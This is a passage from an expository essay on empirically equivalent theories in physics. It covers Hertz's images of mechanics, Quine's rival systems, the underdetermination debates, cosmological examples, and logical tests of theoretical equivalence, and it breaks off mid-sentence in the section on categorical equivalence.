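# Empirically equivalent theories, gauge freedom and dualities: one ontology or several?

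## Theories that predict the same but describe different worlds

Two theories are empirically equivalent when they agree on every possible observation, including those that nobody will ever make. Such theories can still look very different. One may contain forces where the other contains an energy function, or a curved space where the other has a flat space and forces that stretch the measuring rods. Physicists and philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether such a pair is a single theory written twice, whether one of the two is better, or whether at most one is true and no evidence will ever show which.

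A theory has variables, which are quantities that can take different values, such as a planet's position or mass. Its laws are rules, usually equations, that restrict which values can occur together or follow one another. Its ontology is the basic objects, properties and variables that exist if the theory is true. In Newton's mechanics, the variables include position, mass and force, the best-known law is F = ma, and the ontology is usually taken to consist of bodies that have mass and the forces that push and pull them through space.

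The qualification "on the usual reading" matters because equations do not specify which of their symbols stand for things. Heinrich Hertz, the physicist whose 1888 experiments revealed electric waves, discussed this in lectures at Kiel in 1884, as Eisenthal (2018) recounts in *Mechanics without Mechanisms*. Hertz argued that even if we cannot imagine an atom without some colour, we should discount the colour because it comes from our imagination and not from the atom.

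Empirical equivalence requires more than agreement on the observations made so far. Newton's theory of gravitation and general relativity agree closely on the orbits of planets far from the sun but differ measurably on Mercury's, so Weatherall (2018), in *Theoretical Equivalence in Physics*, counts them as empirically inequivalent. Theoretical equivalence is a stronger relation that holds when two theories have the same content about the world, including the parts we don't observe. Newton's *Principia* in Latin and the same book in English are a clear case. Philosophers call the choice between incompatible theories underdetermined when the evidence does not settle which is true.

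### A point on a plane, and a harder case

A point on a plane has Cartesian coordinates (x, y), its distances along two perpendicular axes. It also has polar coordinates (r, θ), its distance from the origin and the angle between that line and the x-axis. The map from one to the other is x = r cos θ, y = r sin θ, and the point (3, 4) becomes r = 5, θ ≈ 53°. The laws change their look too. For a particle with nothing acting on it, the Cartesian equations are

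ẍ = 0, ÿ = 0

(each dot means a rate of change), and the polar equations are

r̈ − rθ̇² = 0, rθ̈ + 2ṙθ̇ = 0.

Both pairs of equations have the same solutions, straight lines at constant speed. The term rθ̇² vanishes with a change of coordinates, but someone who had seen only the second pair might take it for an outward push and add it to the ontology.

Away from the origin, this map is a one-to-one function, so it loses no information about values, but it need not preserve anything else just because it is one-to-one. An isomorphism is a one-to-one map that also preserves some stated structure. For example, doubling every number preserves order and sums but not products, since 3 × 4 = 12 doubles to 24, while 6 × 8 = 48. A claim that two theories are isomorphic is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which structure is preserved. The map between the two coordinate systems preserves distance,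 because r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂ cos(θ₁ − θ₂) always equals (x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)².

Newtonian and Lagrangian mechanics are the contested case. In Newton's mechanics, a physicist lists the forces on each body and computes its acceleration from F = ma. In 1788 Joseph-Louis Lagrange replaced the forces with a single function, now called the Lagrangian, which belongs to the system as a whole and reflects its energy. In standard cases, the same motions follow from it.

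Everyone already agrees that the coordinates are labels for points on a plane, but there is no such agreement about forces. If forces are real pushes and pulls, Lagrange's method either leaves out something real or represents it less visibly. If a force is only a step in calculating a motion, his method leaves out nothing. Whether he proposed a new theory therefore depends, as Weatherall puts it, on what one takes the content of a theory to be. Lagrange's method and the force-based one give the same trajectories, so computing more of them will not settle the question.

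### Three verdicts

People can reach one of three verdicts about such a pair, and what they must give up to accept each one depends on what they already think theories are for. A realist holds that claims about unobserved things are true or false and that the aim of science is to get them right. An empiricist holds that observation is the only evidence; strict empiricists add that a theory has no content beyond what observation can test. A conventionalist holds that where observation leaves a choice open, people settle it by definition, much as they choose between metres and feet.

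A strict empiricist automatically counts theories that make the same predictions as one theory in two notations. Weatherall names Reichenbach, Grünbaum and Salmon among the philosophers who took empirical equivalence to be sufficient for theoretical equivalence, and gives two of their motives: operationalism, on which a theory is only a tool for prediction, and positivism, on which untestable assertions have no meaning. A conventionalist reaches the same verdict just as easily. A realist who accepts it has to give up belief in whatever appears in only one of the two formulations. For example, someone who calls Newton's and Lagrange's mechanics one theory can no longer count forces as basic ingredients of the world, unless Lagrange's version also contains them under another description.

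One view is that the two theories are distinct, but one is preferable for a stated reason, such as having fewer entities or no idle structure. Clark Glymour, who defended realism on this question in the 1970s, also argued that the same evidence can confirm one of two empirically equivalent theories better than the other. A realist needs an argument that the stated reason bears on truth, and such an argument is hard to give when the reason is simplicity. An empiricist or a conventionalist can accept the preference without that argument, but only as a matter of convenience.

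If two theories are rivals and there is no reason to prefer either, a realist must say that at most one of them is true and that nobody will ever find out which. An empiricist can use either theory while believing only its observable consequences. A conventionalist cannot really regard them as rivals, because if there is no fact for them to disagree about, the choice between them is one of definition and the theories are equivalent. John Norton argues that nobody else should accept that there are equally good rivals either, because theories that agree on everything observable will turn out to be equivalent or unequal in merit. His claim depends on how hard it is to establish full agreement.

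### Hertz's images of mechanics

In 1892 Hertz wrote that Maxwell's theory is Maxwell's system of equations, and that any theory which leads to the same equations is a form of it. He knew three such forms: Maxwell's own, a limiting case of Helmholtz's electrodynamics, and his own. Hertz counted them as one theory even though they assumed different underlying processes, whereas in mechanics he came close to treating such theories as different.

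In *Principles of Mechanics*, published posthumously in 1894, Heinrich Hertz called theories "images" (*Bilder*) of things. The one requirement for an image is that what follows from it in thought must match what follows in nature from the things it depicts. Several images can meet this requirement. Hüttemann, in *Pluralism and the Hypothetical in Heinrich Hertz's Philosophy of Science*, sets out the three that Hertz compared. The customary image has space, time, mass and force as its basic concepts, with Newton's laws and d'Alembert's principle. The energy image has space, time, mass and energy, with Hamilton's principle. Hertz's own image has only space, time and mass, with a single law.

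The law is that every free system persists in its state of rest or of uniform motion along a straightest path. To see how that could replace forces, take a system of n material points. Its configuration space has 3n dimensions, one for each coordinate of each point, so that a single location in this space fixes where all the points are. Hertz in effect measured distance there by

ds² = Σ mᵢ dxᵢ²,

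which gives heavier points more weight. Rigid connections between the points confine the system to a curved surface inside the space, and the system moves at constant speed along the straightest path which that surface allows. Where Newton has a force bending the path of a planet, Hertz has connections to hidden masses. Eisenthal illustrates the idea with a gyroscope spinning inside a closed box: the box resists certain changes in its motion, and this resistance could mimic the action of an outside force field.

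Hertz used three criteria to compare images. An image is permissible if it is logically consistent, and correct if its consequences match experience. If two images meet both criteria, the more appropriate one is the one that depicts more of the essential relations of its object or, if they are equal in this, the one that contains fewer empty relations. His example of emptiness was a piece of iron lying on a table. On the customary account, every atom in the universe attracts every atom of the iron, and magnetic, electrical and molecular forces also act on it. Some of these forces are strong enough to tear the iron apart, but they all happen to cancel, so it stays where it is.

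Not all of Hertz's readers thought that replacing force with hidden masses was an improvement. Boltzmann tried to construct the hidden mechanisms and failed even in simple cases, and Mach complained of "fantastic" fictions. Since the number of invisible masses is unlimited, it is not obvious whether the image with them or the image with force has fewer empty relations. Eisenthal defends Hertz by arguing that the hidden masses were never a proposal about what mechanical systems consist of, and that their role is to rule out knowledge of any such underlying parts. This answers Boltzmann's objection, but it also weakens the claim that Hertz's image has a better ontology, as opposed to a tidier set of concepts.

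Schiemann reads Hertz as admitting many theories of one reality. According to Lützen's *Mechanistic Images in Geometric Form* (2005), Hertz viewed theories as images of the world and not as the true design behind the phenomena. He certainly allowed some variety. Nordmann, in *The Mechanics of Representation and the Problem of Life*, quotes a passage in which Hertz concedes that his rules for measuring time, space and mass are partly arbitrary. As in the polar-coordinates case, other measures would change the form of his statements but not the experiences they express. Of the force image and his own, however, Hertz wrote that "they cannot both at the same time be correct", and he looked forward to a decisive battle between them. Hüttemann concludes that Hertz's pluralism was temporary, and the passage leaves little room for another reading. It follows that Hertz did not regard these two images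 as empirically equivalent in the strict sense. They agreed on all the experience available in 1894, but he expected later experience to distinguish them.

### Quine's rival systems of the world

In *On empirically equivalent systems of the world* (1975), the American philosopher W. V. Quine removed that way out by considering theories that agree on all possible observations. According to Weatherall, Quine asked whether such theories must always be rivals or whether some of them are the same theory. Like Glymour, he looked to translation for the answer: two theories are equivalent if one can systematically translate the assertions of each into assertions of the other while preserving their truth. Logicians have since made this idea precise in several ways.

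Quine gives his clearest examples in *Pursuit of Truth* (1990). One can replace every object in a theory with a proxy, such as replacing each body with the region of space and time it fills, and reinterpret every predicate to match. The resulting theory has entirely different objects, but Quine saw no reason to count the two as different theories. Theories can also contradict each other only in their wording. Straight lines always meet in Riemann's geometry but not in Euclid's. The two geometries still agree about the surface of a sphere if "straight line" in Riemann's is read as "great circle" in Euclid's.

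In an example from Henri Poincaré, one theory describes an infinite space containing rigid bodies, and the other describes a finite spherical space in which all bodies shrink as they move away from the centre. No observation can distinguish the two. But the finite theory makes essential use of the term "centre of space", and nothing in the infinite theory corresponds to it.

Quine then imagined a complete system of the world, empirically equivalent to ours and just as simple, with terms that we cannot translate. In case the two systems contradict each other, he adopted a suggestion from Donald Davidson: spell the theoretical word responsible for the contradiction differently in each system, so that neither denies a sentence the other affirms. A sectarian then holds to one system and treats the foreign terms of the other as meaningless, while an ecumenist counts both systems as true, each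 in its own vocabulary. Quine admitted that he had wavered between these positions, and decided that the choice was a question of words.

Writing "force₁" and "force₂" removes the contradiction between the two theories, but a realist will not accept this as a solution because it leaves open whether the world contains the first, the second or both. Quine's closing comparison does not help his case much either. He likened the two systems to two ways of finding the diameter of a sphere that nobody can enter, either with calipers or by measuring the circumference with a tape and dividing by π. Both methods yield the same quantity, so the comparison fits one theory in two notations better than it fits two rival theories.

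People who study how minds form concepts took up the question because two learners, whether people or AI systems, could predict the same things with quite different internal variables. Nothing would then guarantee that one learner's concepts translate into the other's. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) start from Quine's indeterminacy and ask when such internal variables must determine each other. They call this relation isomorphism, although it requires only a one-to-one function.

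### The order of the checks

A verdict on a particular pair is easier to defend if the questions come in a fixed order.

1. Confirm that the predictions agree, over every situation to which either theory applies.
2. Write the map between the theories in both directions, and name the structure that it preserves.
3. See what the map leaves out. At the origin of the plane every value of θ belongs to the same point, so the map to Cartesian coordinates discards the angle there. In Poincaré's example the remainder is the centre of space.
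4. Decide whether the remainder stands for anything. Nobody supposes that a point at the origin really had an angle. About a centre of space people can disagree.
5. State what the two theories share, in terms that favour neither. For the plane this is the points and the distances between them.

Most of the philosophy is in the fourth step. If neither theory's remainder represents anything, the two are one theory in two notations. If only one theory has a remainder that its defenders take seriously, they have to say what it explains, and their opponents have to say how they manage without it. Whichever side does better has the reason that the second verdict requires. If both remainders are meant to represent something real, but the things they represent cannot both exist and there is no reason to prefer either, the theories are rivals. For Hertz's images, the remainders at the fourth step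 would be forces on one side and hidden masses on the other. But Hertz expected experience to decide between the images, so by his own account they fail at the first step.

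## Checking that two theories really make the same predictions

Two theories pass the first check only if they agree on every possible observation. That is hard to establish, and people often claim it when they have shown something weaker.

### Data so far, data for ever, and all possible observations

In the early 1950s cosmologists had two serious theories of the expanding universe. In the Steady State theory the universe looks much the same at all times, and in the Big Bang theory it has been evolving from a hot, dense beginning. Both fitted the few measurements then available. By the mid-1960s astronomers had counted radio sources at different distances, measured the helium in stars and galaxies, and found relic microwave radiation at about 3 degrees above absolute zero. *The Spectre of Underdetermination in Modern Cosmology* (Ferreira, Wolf and Read, 2025) recounts how these results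 fitted the Big Bang theory and contradicted the Steady State theory. The two theories had agreed only on the early measurements. Worrall (2009), in *Underdetermination, realism and empirical equivalence*, calls this kind of agreement data equivalence, to distinguish it from empirical equivalence.

Some theories agree on all the data that anyone could ever collect but still disagree about what could be observed. An observer can see only the part of the universe whose light has had time to arrive. In 1977 Clark Glymour and David Malament described pairs of different universes that a single observer could not tell apart even in an infinite lifetime. The observations of all observers together would distinguish the universes, but nobody could collect them all.

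The difference between two theories can also be too small for any given instrument to detect. In Maxwell's electromagnetism the photon, the particle of light, has no mass. Proca's rival theory gives it a mass m, and the potential around a charge at rest then falls off with distance r as e^(−mcr/ħ)/r instead of 1/r. An experiment that finds no deviation from 1/r only sets an upper limit on m, so infinitely many smaller masses remain possible. A good enough experiment could reveal the photon's mass if it has one, but if it has none, no experiment will ever rule out every nonzero mass. J. Brian Pitts named this situation permanent underdetermination. Wolf and Read (2025) stress in *Navigating permanent underdetermination in dark energy and inflationary cosmology* that such theories are empirically inequivalent, so nobody can dismiss them as one theory in two notations.

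### A neutral description of the observations

Establishing full empirical equivalence takes a proof, because checking cases one at a time can't establish it. The proof needs a description of the observations that doesn't assume either theory. Suppose one theory has a curved space and the other has a flat space with forces that distort measuring rods. The description can include "the end of the rod touches the mark" but not "the rod is still one metre long", because the theories differ on whether a rod keeps its length when moved.

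Sometimes one theory can't describe a situation that the other can. Weatherall's examples are Newtonian gravitation near a black hole and classical electrodynamics for a measurement of an electron's spin. It is fair to call the two theories inequivalent in such cases. But theories that describe a situation very differently may still make the same predictions, because there may be a systematic translation between the descriptions. Bohmian mechanics, for example, is a quantum theory in which particles always have definite positions, and it treats every measurement as a measurement of position. The proofs that its predictions match those of standard quantum mechanics depend on assumptions about which instruments are possible.

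The empiricist philosopher Bas van Fraassen defined empirical equivalence in terms of a theory's models. A model is a complete situation that the theory's laws allow, and its empirical substructure is the part that represents what we could observe. Two theories are empirically equivalent if every model of one has a counterpart in the other with an isomorphic empirical substructure. The definition is clear, but it doesn't specify which part of a model is observable.

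### The argument for underdetermination

Many philosophers have argued from empirically equivalent theories to a general conclusion about science. Their argument has three premises.

1. Every theory has an empirically equivalent rival.
2. The rival is a different theory, which contradicts the first about something unobserved.
3. Evidence bears on a theory only through the theory's observable consequences.
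4. Therefore all possible evidence supports the theory and its rival equally.
5. Therefore no possible evidence can justify believing one and not the other.

The starting point is the French physicist Pierre Duhem's argument that physicists can't test a hypothesis in isolation. One of his examples is the claim that polarized light vibrates parallel to its plane of polarization. To get a prediction from this claim, a physicist needs many other assumptions about optics, including that the darkening of a photographic plate measures the intensity of light. If the hypothesis H and the auxiliary assumptions A₁, …, Aₙ together imply an observation O, and O fails to occur, then H or at least one of the auxiliaries is false, but logic alone doesn't determine which. A physicist can therefore keep H by giving up one of the auxiliaries, and each such repair produces a different system that fits the data.

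Kyle Stanford calls this holist underdetermination in *The Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, and separates it from contrastive underdetermination, in which the evidence for one theory supports others equally well. Duhem's point doesn't establish contrastive underdetermination. As Worrall objects, Duhem's method produces only a data-equivalent rival, and there is no reason to think the evidence supports it as well as it supports the original. Two repaired systems will usually disagree about some later experiment. Duhem thought physicists' good sense eventually decides between them.

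Quine's claim is stronger. In "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951) he applied it to everything people believe, including mathematics and logic, and argued that experience constrains this whole system only at its edges. In 1975 he wrote of a theory's hypotheses that "surely there are alternative hypothetical substructures that would surface in the same observable ways." He didn't give a method for finding them, so he asserted that they exist without showing it. He also doubted that anyone could reach a rival system of the whole world by repeating Duhem's local repairs.

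### Newton's universe at two speeds

Van Fraassen gave an example in which the rival theories really exist. Newton believed in absolute space, so for him the universe as a whole has some absolute velocity. If we add to Newton's laws the statement that the universe's centre of mass moves at absolute velocity v, we get a different theory for each value of v, and these theories all contradict one another.

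Imagine a universe that contains only two lumps of clay, A (1 kg) and B (3 kg). They start 40 km apart, move towards each other and stick together when they meet. In one theory v is zero, and in the other it is 100 km/s in the direction from A to B.

| | v = 0 | v = 100 km/s |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute velocity of A | 3 km/s | 103 km/s |
| Absolute velocity of B | −1 km/s | 99 km/s |
| Velocity of A relative to B | 4 km/s | 4 km/s |
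| Time until they meet | 10 s | 10 s |
| Distance of the meeting place from A's starting point in absolute space | 30 km | 1,030 km |
| Kinetic energy before they meet | 6 MJ | 20,006 MJ |
| Kinetic energy after they meet | 0 | 20,000 MJ |
| Heat released | 6 MJ | 6 MJ |

The two theories disagree about the absolute velocities, the kinetic energies and the place of the collision, but they agree about what someone could observe, namely when the lumps meet and how hot the clay gets.

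This holds for any number of bodies. If xᵢ(t) is the position of body i in the theory with v = 0, its position in the other theory is xᵢ(t) + vt. Since vt is the same for every body, it cancels from every difference xᵢ − xⱼ. Since v is constant, vt also drops out of every acceleration. If forces depend only on the distances between bodies and their relative velocities, F = ma holds in both theories or in neither.

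### Laudan and Leplin on auxiliaries and evidence

That condition about forces is an auxiliary assumption, and such assumptions change. In *Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination* (1991), Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argue that nobody can declare two theories permanently equivalent, because later discoveries may connect what is now unobservable with something instruments can detect.

Nineteenth-century physics came close to providing an auxiliary hypothesis that would distinguish van Fraassen's theories, which differ only in v, the absolute velocity they assign to the universe's centre of mass. Many physicists then thought that light travels at about 300,000 km/s through an ether. Suppose that the ether is at rest in absolute space, and consider an observer at rest relative to the universe's centre of mass. If v is zero, this observer should measure the same speed of light in all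 directions. If v is 100 km/s, the observer should measure 299,900 km/s for light moving in the direction of v and 300,100 km/s for light moving the other way. Frost-Arnold and Magnus (2010), in *The Identical Rivals Response to Underdetermination*, note that mid-nineteenth-century physicists could reasonably have hoped to measure the Earth's absolute velocity through the ether. The experiments found no effect of motion through the ether on the measured speed of light.

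This shows that an equivalence can fail when the surrounding physics changes, but not that every equivalence will. Frost-Arnold and Magnus compare standard particle physics with standard particle physics plus an undetectable dragon in a garage. Being able to imagine a future "dragonometer" is hardly a reason to expect one.

Laudan and Leplin also reject the premise that evidence can support a theory only by being one of its observable consequences. A report of one black crow supports the claim that the next crow will be black, although neither statement implies the other. A true consequence can also fail to support a hypothesis. The hypothesis that regular scripture reading causes puberty in young males implies that a boy who regularly reads scripture will reach puberty. He does, but nobody counts this as support, because every credible competing hypothesis implies it too.

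So theories with the same consequences need not have the same support. How far does this help? For two theories and evidence E, probability theory gives

P(T₁|E) / P(T₂|E) = [P(E|T₁) / P(E|T₂)] × [P(T₁) / P(T₂)].

If both theories make E equally probable, the first factor on the right is 1 and E doesn't change the odds. Indirect evidence can then help only through the prior odds, for instance because one theory fits better with other theories that have strong independent support. This is a real advantage for many pairs, but it can't favor one of van Fraassen's velocities over another, since each value of v enters the laws in the same way and nothing outside mechanics singles one out.

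### Norton on equivalences that someone can prove

Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory*, argues against the premise that an empirically equivalent rival is a different theory. To prove that two theories have the same observable consequences, we must first describe those consequences. In practice the description will use each theory's central terms, because if the consequences could be stated compactly without them, the theory would contain idle structure. The proof must then connect the two theories' terms, which is feasible only if the theories have similar structures.

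If each theory converts into the other without loss, they are probably one theory. But if one theory contains something with no counterpart in the other, that thing is a strong candidate for surplus structure, because the other theory makes the same predictions without it. The absolute velocity v is an example, and most physicists now regard it as a fiction rather than an unknowable fact.

Norton claims only that if a proof of equivalence is short enough for a journal article, we can't exclude that the two theories are variants of a single theory. So we can't infer from the known examples that every theory has an empirically equivalent rival. His claim leaves open whether there are rivals so unlike our theories that nobody could prove them equivalent, and such rivals could never be among the known examples.

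Frost-Arnold and Magnus reply that we should discard a candidate for surplus structure only if there is good evidence that the world doesn't contain it. They illustrate this with Einstein's 1905 paper on relativity. When a magnet and a wire move relative to each other, a current flows in the wire. On the older account, a moving magnet produces an electric field, whereas moving the wire near a magnet at rest produces an electromotive force in the wire without such a field. The current is the same in both cases. Einstein concluded that there is only one situation and that absolute motion doesn't exist. Galileo had considered passengers below deck who can't tell whether their ship is moving, but he assumed that there was still a fact about whether it was moving.

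Frost-Arnold and Magnus argue that Norton and his opponents, Laudan and Leplin, all accept that truly equivalent theories are identical. Norton infers that two theories are identical because they are equivalent, while Laudan and Leplin infer that two theories can't be truly equivalent because they are different. Neither inference works as a general policy, and a realist like Glymour would reject the shared assumption. Frost-Arnold and Magnus advise against merging two theories when the extra structure in one of them is useful for developing it further, or when there is evidence that later observations will detect that structure.

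Bradley (2019), in *The Non-Equivalence of Einstein and Lorentz*, offers a counterexample. Hendrik Lorentz's ether theory agrees with Einstein's special relativity about slowed clocks and shortened rods, and Norton holds that dropping the ether's state of rest turns Lorentz's theory into Einstein's. Bradley argues that this misunderstands the ether's role in Lorentz's theory, and that one must consider a theory's whole conceptual framework. For Lorentz, the ether carried the electromagnetic field, and motion through it explained why rods shorten. Dropping the ether therefore removes that explanation, which Einstein's theory replaces with a different account of space and time. This is a good objection to treating the two as one theory, but less clearly an objection to Norton's milder claim that one theory may be better than the other, since no observation fixes which state of motion is the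 ether's state of rest.

### Rivals from a recipe, and rivals nobody has thought of

André Kukla proposed a way to construct a rival to any theory T. The rival, T′, is the claim that everything observable happens as T predicts but all of T's claims about unobserved things are false. T′ contradicts T but makes the same observable predictions, so if T′ counts as a theory, every theory has an empirically equivalent rival.

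Norton calls such rivals gratuitously impoverished. He compares T′ with a geology in which God made the world in 4004 BC complete with fossils. To work out which fossils there should be, a defender of this geology must use the ancient history in ordinary geology and then deny that it happened. The fossils are evidence for that history and don't support 4004 BC over, say, 8008 BC. This argument is convincing to anyone who thinks that observations can support claims about the unobserved. Van Fraassen's own position is more cautious than Kukla's recipe, because he neither believes nor denies what T says about the unobserved.

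Kyle Stanford's problem of unconceived alternatives requires neither a recipe nor empirical equivalence. It is a historical worry, which PhilPapers, an index of philosophical research, traces back to Lawrence Sklar in 1975. Scientists have repeatedly accepted the best theory they could think of when the same evidence supported another theory that nobody had yet conceived. In 1850 the known motions of the planets would have fitted general relativity as well as they fitted Newton's theory, but general relativity was not developed until 65 years later. Such cases are a reason to doubt that our current theories include the true one. They give no reason to think that any two current theories are equivalent, because later evidence can settle such cases once someone has conceived the alternative.

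### Dark energy and inflation

Cosmologists may never have the data to choose between some current models. Most cosmologists think the expansion of the universe accelerated for a short time very early on, a period called inflation. The expansion is accelerating again now, and they call the cause dark energy. The simplest models explain either period with a scalar field φ, which has one value at each point of space. The field has a potential energy V(φ) and moves towards lower values of V, much as a ball rolls down a slope. Models differ in the shape of V(φ).

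Observations probe only a short stretch of inflation and give cosmologists a handful of numbers. One is the spectral index, which describes how the unevenness of the early universe varies with scale. Cosmologists have measured it as 0.9649 ± 0.0042. A catalogue of inflation models listed 118 in 2014 and 283 ten years later, and according to Ferreira and colleagues, many are viable.

Cosmologists usually describe dark energy with two numbers: w₀, the present ratio of its pressure to its energy density, and wₐ, which describes how that ratio changes. If dark energy is constant, these are −1 and 0. In early 2025 Wolf and Read put the evidence for change from the DESI galaxy survey at 4σ. If that evidence holds up, it will rule out a constant but leave many models of a changing field. Those models can also behave like a constant, so they could still fit the data if the evidence fades.

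Wolf and Read compare two models of such a field, which one can write in simple form as

hilltop: V = V₀(1 − x²/4)

pNGB: V = V₀(1 + cos x)/2 = V₀(1 − x²/4 + x⁴/48 − …),

where x measures how far the field has moved from the top of its slope. (The initials stand for pseudo-Nambu–Goldstone boson, a type of particle.) At x = 0.2 the two potentials differ by about one part in 30,000. Further down they separate. The hilltop potential falls below zero beyond x = 2, and the universe eventually collapses. The pNGB potential reaches its minimum, zero, at x = π. The field then oscillates there and the acceleration ends peacefully.

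So the two models are not empirically equivalent, because observers in the distant future would see very different things. But the models agree, as closely as one likes, on what anyone can measure in the present era. The problem is also harder to dismiss than van Fraassen's, because someone who cares only about predictions still wants to know whether the universe will collapse.

Wolf and Read think that new kinds of measurement will almost certainly not help. Other signals would be fainter, and if cosmologists detected one, they would have to adopt models with more parameters, which would probably be even harder to tell apart. Ferreira and colleagues compare the situation to Brownian motion, the jitter of pollen grains in water. Einstein used it to work out the size of molecules, but physicists could never have learned the structure of atoms from it. They learned that from the thousands of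 precise lines measured in spectroscopy, and cosmology has no equivalent for inflation or dark energy.

This is a forecast about instruments, not a proof. The prospects for dark matter already look somewhat better, because laboratories can search for its particles directly. A few inflation models are also specific enough for experiments to rule out. One uses the Higgs field, which physicists already know, and predicts gravitational waves that the next generation of experiments should be able to detect.

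### Signs that an equivalence is partial or temporary

A proof that covers only the equations of motion may not be enough, because predictions also depend on boundary conditions. For example, the same equations can describe a fluid that sticks to the walls of a pipe and one that slides along them, but the second flows through faster. Wolf and Read (2023), in *Respecting Boundaries*, argue that philosophers have overlooked boundary conditions when comparing general relativity with teleparallel gravity, a reformulation of it. The two theories have the same equations of motion, but their Lagrangians differ by a term that matters only at a boundary. Wolf and Read think one can potentially restore the equivalence, but only by specifying what happens at the boundary.

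If two theories' predictions match only because someone keeps adjusting a parameter, that also suggests the theories aren't equivalent. For example, each new limit on the photon's mass excludes some versions of massive electromagnetism, and its defenders move to a smaller mass, but no single version is equivalent to Maxwell's theory.

People sometimes admit that two theories make different predictions but dismiss the difference as too small to matter. David Bohm compared one predicted difference between his theory and standard quantum mechanics to the chance that a kettle on a fire will freeze. Norton points out that one could have said the same of the difference between ordinary thermodynamics and the theory that heat is the motion of molecules, which physicists eventually observed in phenomena other than heated kettles.

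Finally, the reason the extra structure is hard to detect matters. Before anyone had built a neutrino detector, physicists had good reason to expect that better versions of known techniques would find neutrinos, so it would have been rash to call them surplus. But a more powerful microscope would not help anyone detect absolute velocity. That would take an instrument that works on an entirely new principle, or a new theory in which absolute velocity has physical effects.

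## Choosing a formal test of whether two theories say the same thing

Once two theories agree on every possible observation, the next step is to define a map between them and state what structure it preserves. Logicians have proposed several tests for such a map, some stricter than others. Two theories can pass one test and fail another, so anyone who calls them equivalent has to specify the test.

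### Logical and definitional equivalence

In logic, a theory consists of a vocabulary and a set of axioms written in it, and a model is any structure that makes the axioms true. Two theories are logically equivalent if they have the same models, and therefore the same theorems. This is the strictest test. It works well for comparing two sets of axioms in the same vocabulary, but theories with different vocabularies always fail it, even when the difference is trivial.

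For example, one theory of order uses the symbol <, with these axioms for all x, y and z:

- x < x is never true.
- If x < y and y < z, then x < z.
- Either x < y, or x = y, or y < x.

Another theory of order uses ≤:

- If x ≤ y and y ≤ x, then x = y.
- If x ≤ y and y ≤ z, then x ≤ z.
- Either x ≤ y or y ≤ x.

The theories are not logically equivalent, because they have no symbol for order in common. But each can define the other's symbol:

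x ≤ y if and only if x < y or x = y

x < y if and only if x ≤ y and x ≠ y.

Adding the definition of ≤ to the first theory and the definition of < to the second gives two theories that contain both symbols and have the same theorems. For instance, the enlarged first theory implies the definition of <, which says that x < y holds exactly when x ≤ y and x ≠ y. In that theory, "x ≤ y and x ≠ y" means "(x < y or x = y) and x ≠ y", which reduces to "x < y and x ≠ y". Since x < x is never true, x < y already implies x ≠ y, so the whole condition is equivalent to x < y. The other proofs are just as short.

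Theories like these are definitionally equivalent. An explicit definition states, in the old vocabulary alone, exactly when a new symbol applies. A definitional extension of a theory is the theory plus such definitions, and two theories are definitionally equivalent if they have definitional extensions that are logically equivalent. A definition can introduce a name or a function only if the theory already implies that exactly one thing fits. The theory of < can't define "the next element after x", because in some orders, such as the order of the fractions, no element comes next.

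Glymour introduced this test to philosophy of science in 1970. Barrett and Halvorson (2015), in *Morita Equivalence*, give three reasons to think that definitions add no content. Each model of the original theory extends in exactly one way to a model of the theory enlarged by definitions. The enlarged theory has no new theorems in the old vocabulary. Every sentence that contains the new symbols is equivalent, in the enlarged theory, to one without them.

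### Quine's translation test and its repair

Under Quine's 1975 test, two theories say the same thing if they are empirically equivalent and if replacing each predicate of one with a formula in the other's vocabulary can make it logically equivalent to the other.

Barrett and Halvorson, in *Glymour and Quine on Theoretical Equivalence*, show that the translation part counts some theories as equivalent that aren't. Suppose that in theory A exactly one thing exists and it is both p and q, and that in theory B exactly one thing exists and it is p. Replacing p in B with "p and q" yields A. But A determines whether each sentence in its vocabulary is true, while B leaves open whether the thing is q. The test isn't even symmetric. One can turn a theory whose only axiom is c = d into a theory with no vocabulary and no axioms, but not the reverse, because an empty vocabulary contains nothing to replace.

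The repair is to require a translation in each direction. Both translations must turn theorems into theorems, and translating any formula there and back must give a formula that the original theory treats as equivalent to it. With F as the translation from T₁ to T₂ and G as the translation back, T₁ must imply

φ ↔ G(F(φ))

for every formula φ in its vocabulary, and T₂ must imply the matching statement for F(G(ψ)). All definitionally equivalent theories pass this test. If two theories have no symbols in common, the two tests agree.

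The tests can disagree when the theories share a symbol. Suppose that according to one theory exactly one thing exists and it is p, and according to the other exactly one thing exists and it is not p. Translating p as "not p" in both directions satisfies the repaired test, but the theories contradict each other, so they are not definitionally equivalent. If we respell p as q in the second theory, as Davidson suggested to Quine, they become definitionally equivalent, with q defined as "not p". The respelling is legitimate only if p meant something different in the second theory, and we can't tell from the formulas whether it did.

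### Morita equivalence and new kinds of object

Explicit definitions can introduce new predicates, but not new kinds of object ("sorts"). A test that allows only explicit definitions therefore rules out some pairs of theories that most mathematicians would call equivalent. For example, Alfred Tarski formulated Euclidean geometry with points as the only sort, Schwabhäuser and Szczerba formulated it with only lines, and David Hilbert used both.

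Morita equivalence, named after the mathematician Kiiti Morita, allows four ways to define a new sort:

- A product sort consists of ordered pairs of old objects.
- A coproduct sort combines the objects of two old sorts without overlap.
- A subsort consists of the old objects that satisfy some formula.
- A quotient sort treats old objects as one object whenever a given equivalence relation holds between them.

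Two theories are Morita equivalent if a finite number of such extensions on each side leads to theories that are logically equivalent.

We can construct the lines of a plane from its points by taking all ordered pairs of distinct points and treating (a, b) and (c, d) as the same object if all four points lie on one straight line. Each resulting object is a line. Similarly, we can construct points from lines by taking pairs of lines that cross and treating two pairs as the same object if all four lines meet in one place.

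Hilary Putnam and Nelson Goodman used the two geometries to argue for conceptual relativity, roughly the view that what exists depends on which concepts one uses. Barrett and Halvorson (2016), in *From Geometry to Conceptual Relativity*, agree that both geometries are, in a precise sense, equally correct, but deny that this undermines realism.

Morita equivalence is not entirely neutral about ontology. For example, a geometry of points is Morita equivalent to the same geometry with ordered pairs of points added as a new sort. That is the right result if a pair is nothing more than its two members, but someone who thinks pairs are further objects will say that the second theory has a larger ontology.

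### Categorical equivalence

These tests apply to theories in first-order logic, but physicists hardly ever write theories that way. They usually specify a theory by its models, such as all the curved spacetimes that satisfy Einstein's equation. Categorical equivalence compares the models directly.

A category consists of objects and arrows between them. Arrows that meet end to end combine into a single arrow, and every object has an identity arrow to itself. To represent a theory, take its models as the objects and the maps that preserve their structure as the arrows. A functor F from one category to another sends objects to objects and arrows to arrows, and respects identities and combinations. The categories are equivalent if some functor between them meets three conditions:

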